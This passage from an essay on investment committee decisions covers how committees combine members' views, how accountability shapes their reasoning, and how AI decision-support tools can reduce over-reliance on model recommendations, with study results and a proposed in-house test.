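Averaging works well when members make different mistakes but badly when they share one. In the case of the Japanese company, whose share price was in dollars and earnings were in yen, seven of eight members miss the error and want to put 2% of the fund into the shares. The eighth notices it and wants none. Under Scherer's rule, her dissent reduces the purchase by only about an eighth. If she can tell the others that the earnings are in yen, the purchase falls to zero.

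A committee member's reason is valuable when the others can check it quickly. "I have a bad feeling about Japan" might influence a meeting just as much, particularly if the chair said it, but nobody could verify it. Discussion is therefore most useful for exchanging facts and finding errors, and the danger is greatest when members negotiate over how optimistic to be.

A committee can separate discussion from the decision. Members submit positions privately, meet to compare facts and question the largest differences, and then submit again privately before anyone averages the positions. The chair could still influence the second round, but could no longer settle the outcome by summarising the discussion. For a single deal, members could submit the amount they would invest, including zero.

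### Answering to someone outside the room

Scherer argues that committees protect their members from accountability. When an investment fails, the minutes record a robust discussion, and nobody can tell whose view drove the decision. Private submissions would fix this by putting each member's position on file. But a trustee may have to explain a decision in court, and an average of eight submitted portfolios has no single rationale. Scherer considers it honest not to give one, because there is no single true explanation of markets either. For the record, members could attach two or three sentences of reasoning to each submission, which would be more informative than a consensus written afterwards.

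In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to explain oneself improves one's thinking only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about how they decided than about the outcome. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that.

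Many committees don't meet the condition that people giving reasons must not know their audience's views. Staff who know that the chief investment officer favours a deal will write a memo that supports it, and members who have heard the chair speak will find reasons to agree. A chair who wants honest reasons should ask for them in writing beforehand and speak last.

Judging people by results is especially unfair in investing, where even skilled committee members often trail the benchmark. Yet Scherer wants year-end results to determine members' bonuses, to give them an incentive to share what they know. Elsewhere he argues against giving the best performers more weight, because skill is so hard to distinguish from luck, and that argument also applies to bonuses. A committee could instead assess whether members checked the facts, gave reasons others could test and changed their minds when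 the evidence changed.

### Writing down a view before seeing the model's

If members record their own positions before they see the recommendation, the model cannot influence all of them at once. The committee also gets a record of how often it changed its mind and, eventually, whether those changes were right.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people manage a simulated portfolio of exchange-traded funds with each of two AI assistants. One assistant recommended trades directly. The other first asked people to write down their plan and reasons, and then commented on them.

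| | Recommended trades | Commented on the person's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades that came from the recommendation, or departed from the written plan | 45% | 23% |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |

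Writing the reasons first took twice as long and gave people less confidence, which may be a good thing. One participant said they followed the direct recommendations "without thinking too much about it". But others found that the comments stayed too close to their own ideas, and 11 of the 21 preferred the assistant that recommended trades. The differences in diversification were small, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test whether they were due to chance. The extra nine minutes per decision would matter little for a $75 million commitment but would add up over hundreds of small trades.

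### Saying what would prove the recommendation wrong

A committee paper can list the facts that would make its recommendation wrong. For the neural network's 3% forecast, it might state that the purchase is unjustified if last year's profit included a one-off gain, or if over the past two years the network's forecasts for similar companies have been no better than a naive forecast. Members can then check for those facts, which is easier than deciding whether the paper is convincing.

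The closest experimental support comes from Srinivasan and Thomason. They showed people reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong when trust in the AI was high, and reasons in the answer's favour when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%, in tests with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions. Making people pause before they answered also reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but it did not make them accept more of the correct advice.

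These results are more encouraging than those for ordinary explanations, perhaps because the reasons countered the mistake people were likely to make at that moment. Participants had to report their trust after every question because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone. A committee can roughly guess its members' trust from the model's recent performance. After three good years, members will probably trust a model too much, so the committee paper should begin with the case against it. After a bad year, they may be about to abandon a model that still works, so the paper should give more space to the case for keeping it.

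### Evidence for and against instead of a verdict

A more radical change is to stop the system from recommending anything. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which the system helps people generate and test hypotheses but leaves the decision to them. CFA Institute describes a version for finance that sets out evidence for and against competing hypotheses. For a cheap share, one hypothesis might be that investors have overreacted to bad news, and another that profits are about to fall. The committee would see the evidence for each, such as past recoveries after similar news for the first and a drop in new orders for the second.

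This works better for a single large decision than for a model that trades thousands of shares. A person or system must also choose which evidence to include. If a language model chooses, its biases can affect the selection, so members should know how it searched and be able to add their own hypotheses.

Results so far are mixed. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and others that compared direct recommendations, a balanced list of evidence, and arguments against the person's own choice. Each approach had advantages and disadvantages, and the task was simple text classification. In a study of airline pilots by Zhang and others, continuous support during the decision led to less over-reliance than recommendations did, and pilots accepted it more readily. Pilots who received both made decisions faster. Reicherts and colleagues also mention work by Chiang and others in which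 a language model argued against the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. This approach is closer to how Mubadala and GIC use their tools.

### Testing the committee's own papers

A fund can test whether stated reasons help its own committee, rather than rely on evidence about used cars and student grades. Staff could take 20 old proposals, insert a serious fault into half of them, and give them to members who have agreed to take part. Each member would see half of the proposals with a full rationale and half with only the recommendation and key figures. For each format, staff could then count how many faults members caught and how many sound proposals they wrongly rejected.

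With eight members, each fault-detection rate would be based on 40 judgements, and the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. One committee could therefore detect only a very large effect. If ten committees used the same proposals and pooled their results, the standard error could fall to about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point effect in most cases.
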